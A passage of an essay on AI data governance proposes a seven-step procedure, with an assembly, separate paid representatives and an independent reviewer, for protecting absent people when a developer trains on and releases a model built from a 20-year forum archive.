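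The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or politics that were not moderate. Compared with the real people, they also rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive and gave answers more favourable to hiring algorithms. A developer that polled twins about training on personal posts could therefore expect answers biased in its favour.

Results look better for twins built from interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a test that divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their answers two weeks later. On a general social survey, twins built from interviews scored 0.83, and those built from basic facts scored 0.74. The score was 0.66 for economic games.

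More recent models have not solved the problem. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used three of them to predict the answers of Dutch survey participants. The best version matched 54 per cent of answers exactly, compared with 48 per cent for a model given no information about the person. It did worst for people with unusual views and on subjective questions. Jia and colleagues found no large gaps by gender, age or type of household, but they did not compare people by education or politics, where Peng and colleagues had found some of their gaps.

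Everyone in these studies had answered questions before researchers built their twin. Nobody can build a good twin of a woman named in a stranger's post without interviewing her, and anyone able to interview her could ask for her opinion directly.

Stand-ins may be more useful for people who can be reached but lack time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, compared three ways for 746 Americans to help divide an AI safety budget. Participants rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending an AI agent that had interviewed them at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy at 6.1. The other members of every discussion were simulated, so the study measures how people felt about being represented, but not whether a real group would reach a fair result.

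In a separate experiment with about 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write at length or cooperate less, if they spoke later, or if they ran on a Claude model. An unassertive person could lose influence merely because of how she briefed her agent. Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them, which seems the right limit.

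### A procedure in seven steps

Assemblies are good at finding out what people want, but they meet briefly and do not bargain. The procedure below therefore pairs an assembly with a representative, who can bargain but may not know on her own what the people she acts for want. It also adds protections that courts have learned to require, often after a settlement went wrong.

1. Define the groups by how the decision affects them, and include people whom nobody can identify.
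2. Publish the plan, and measure how many people in each group have seen it and understood that it concerns them.
3. Appoint a separate representative for each group whose gain would be another's loss.
4. Pay the representatives from a fund that the developer fills but does not control, and pay them the same whatever they conclude.
5. Limit what they may agree to. They can negotiate conditions, but they cannot give up anyone's legal claims or right to object.
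6. Make the developer answer each request, with reasons, before an independent reviewer who can see the evidence and stop a step that nobody could reverse.
7. Reopen the decision if harm appears, or if it turns out that nobody represented an affected group.

The fourth step removes an incentive that class counsel had in the Clearview case, where they were paid only if a deal went through. The fifth is needed because a representative's agreement doesn't count as the consent of people who didn't choose her.

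### Twenty years of forum posts

Suppose a developer offers to buy the archive of a public forum where people have discussed illness, debt, parenting and local news since 2006. The archive contains 300 million posts from ten million accounts. The developer wants to train a model on the posts and release the weights.

Two million accounts are live and have working email addresses, so their owners can receive a message, elect a representative and opt out individually. Some will be glad to contribute and others will refuse, but they need only one representative because each owner can make their own choice. That representative would ask for a clear notice, three months to decide, and a share of the money.

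She can also bargain over payment for the eight million authors with closed or dormant accounts, who have the same interest in a good price. But they cannot log in to opt out, and some are dead. Deleting an account is the closest many of them could have come to refusing, so she should ask the developer to leave out posts from deleted accounts. For dormant accounts, the developer could leave out posts in the sections on health and debt.

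People named in someone else's posts need a different representative from the person who wrote them. Suppose a man wrote in 2011 about his former wife's depression and gave her full name. He may want his posts used to train the model, but she would want this one left out. Nobody knows how many people are in her position, but the reviewer can estimate the scale without tracing anyone. If readers bound to secrecy check 2,000 random posts and find that 60 identify a living person other than the author, then about 3 per cent of the archive, or nine million posts, does the same. The true figure would probably be between seven and eleven million.

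An assembly of people who have never used the forum could tell this group's representative what matters most to them. She would probably ask the developer to remove posts that link a named private person to illness, crime, sex or debt, and to replace other private names with placeholders. She would also want testers to try to extract such facts from the finished model, and the developer to destroy the archive after training.

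The people the model later harms may have no connection with the forum. One might take a dangerous dose of medicine because the model repeated bad advice from an old thread. Another might be harassed by someone who downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. Their representative resembles a future claims representative but has far less to base a forecast on. She would ask for tests on altered copies of the model as well as the original, a reserve to compensate victims, and a period in which the developer offers the model only through its own service. She would also want the developer to keep the archive, because a victim may need it to show where the bad advice came from.

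That last request conflicts with what the former wife's representative wants. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy and open it only to investigate a claim. This is probably the best compromise, though a leak could still harm the former wife, and the victim would have to ask permission to see the evidence.

The groups also compete for money. If the developer pays $20 million, dividing it equally among the accounts gives each author $2. If the money is held in reserve instead, it could pay 200 injured people $100,000 each. The case for separate representatives is strongest here, because a single representative would face pressure from two million authors who can write to her and none from victims who do not yet know they are victims.

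Representation and notice would also need a budget. In *Bartz*, the administrator's costs came to about 1 per cent of the settlement fund. The same share of a $200 million project would be $2 million, which should cover three representatives, an assembly, technical advisers and a survey to measure how many people the notice reached. The survey should ask a random sample of adults whether they have heard of the plan and whether they think it could affect them.

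### The order of the decisions

Some of the developer's choices leave room for correction and others do not.

| Choice | What the developer can do if it was a mistake |
|---|---|
| Leave posts out | Add them to a later model |
| Train on the posts | Train again without them, at great expense |
| Offer the model only through its own service | Change the filters, or withdraw the model |
| Release the weights | Warn people and stop issuing new versions, but not recall the copies |

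Pistilli and Trevelin warn that patterns from the old data can persist after retraining, so the developer should leave doubtful posts out at first. It should then train the model, offer it through its own service for six months, and only then ask the reviewer for permission to release the weights. The representatives could accept the earlier steps without agreeing to the release.

The seventh step of the procedure is much less effective after a release. If testers find in the fourth month that the model reveals the former wife's illness, the developer can withdraw it and train again. If they find this a year after the weights are public, reopening the decision can get her compensation and change the next model, but other people will still have the old one.

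### No judge, and little to bargain with

The procedure depends on a reviewer, and no law requires a developer to accept one. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a similar gap in the industry's own plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety testing before release. They say they have modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A government agency oversees that body, but none oversees the new authority. The accord on AI safety that company leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

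The best reply is a contract. The forum's owner could refuse to sell the archive unless the developer accepts the procedure, and in many countries the agreement could give the representatives a right to enforce it in court. This works only if the developer needs the owner's cooperation and the owner cares about more than the price. A developer that copies the posts from the web signs no contract, and the only adequate reply in that case is legislation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence from governments would protect the assembly from political pressure, but governments are best able to enforce its decisions.

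A related objection is that a representative without a legal claim has nothing to bargain with. Clearview offered money to end lawsuits. People who post on the forum have some bargaining power because they can withdraw their posts, and Kyi and colleagues cite research on "data strikes", in which users together withhold data that a company needs. In Europe, the former wife could object under data protection law if she knew about the post. People whom the model will injure in 2029 can't withhold data or object.

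Bankruptcy law partly answers the objection. A company that needs an injunction has to deal with the future claims representative, even though she has no vote. The representative of future victims would have the same kind of power if the developer could not release the weights without the reviewer's decision. Only a contract or a law can impose that requirement, so where neither exists, the objection still applies to future victims.

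### Secrecy, loyalty and delay

Developers treat training methods and unflattering test results as trade secrets, so representatives cannot see much of the information they need. American courts often handle this problem by letting lawyers see confidential documents that their clients may not. The same rule would work for the representatives and their technical advisers. Under it, though, the former wife could not check whether her representative had understood the evidence.

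Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could debate confidential information on people's behalf. This would include many more views, but an ordinary person would be even less able to judge what their agent did. The developer should at least not supply the agent, since the choice of model affected how much influence agents had. The replies to the problem of secrecy therefore make oversight possible, but not public.

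Representatives can also become too close to the developer. Kyi and colleagues want regulators or privacy groups with no stake in the outcome to run assemblies. A developer would find it hard to win over assembly members, because a new assembly would have new members. Professional representatives are easier to win over, since they may hope for more appointments and few people have the expertise. The reviewer should choose them from several candidates, none nominated by the developer, and publish what each representative asked for and obtained. The assembly could then judge whether the former wife's representative had pressed its requests. There is no good solution for future victims, because nobody can make that judgment for them and a timid representative might go unnoticed until people were hurt.

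Delay is the most serious objection, because it also harms absent people. If a rural clinic is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, it can use the model only by running the weights on its own computers. A delay in releasing the weights would therefore keep its patients waiting without their knowledge. According to Austin, 86 per cent of Americans in one poll would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but such a poll cannot represent the few who would lose most by waiting.

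How much people lose during a pause depends heavily on what they can use in the meantime. Suppose the released model would be worth $10 a month to each of a million people. A six-month wait with no access would cost them $60 million, but if the developer's own service gave them 80 per cent of the benefit, the wait would cost them $12 million. Suppose also that the wait would reveal any fault that would otherwise cause $1 billion of harm. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 6 per cent with no access, or above 1.2 per cent with the service. These figures are invented, and a real reviewer would have to guess the chance of a fault, but people lose much less by waiting if the developer offers the service first.

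It does not help the clinic. Its patients should have their own representative from the start, who might ask the reviewer to let a few hospitals run the weights under contract during the six months. The reviewer should also have a fixed deadline for deciding, so that nobody can block a release merely by asking for more studies. Even so, later access cannot make up for the loss to a patient whom the model would have helped in those months.
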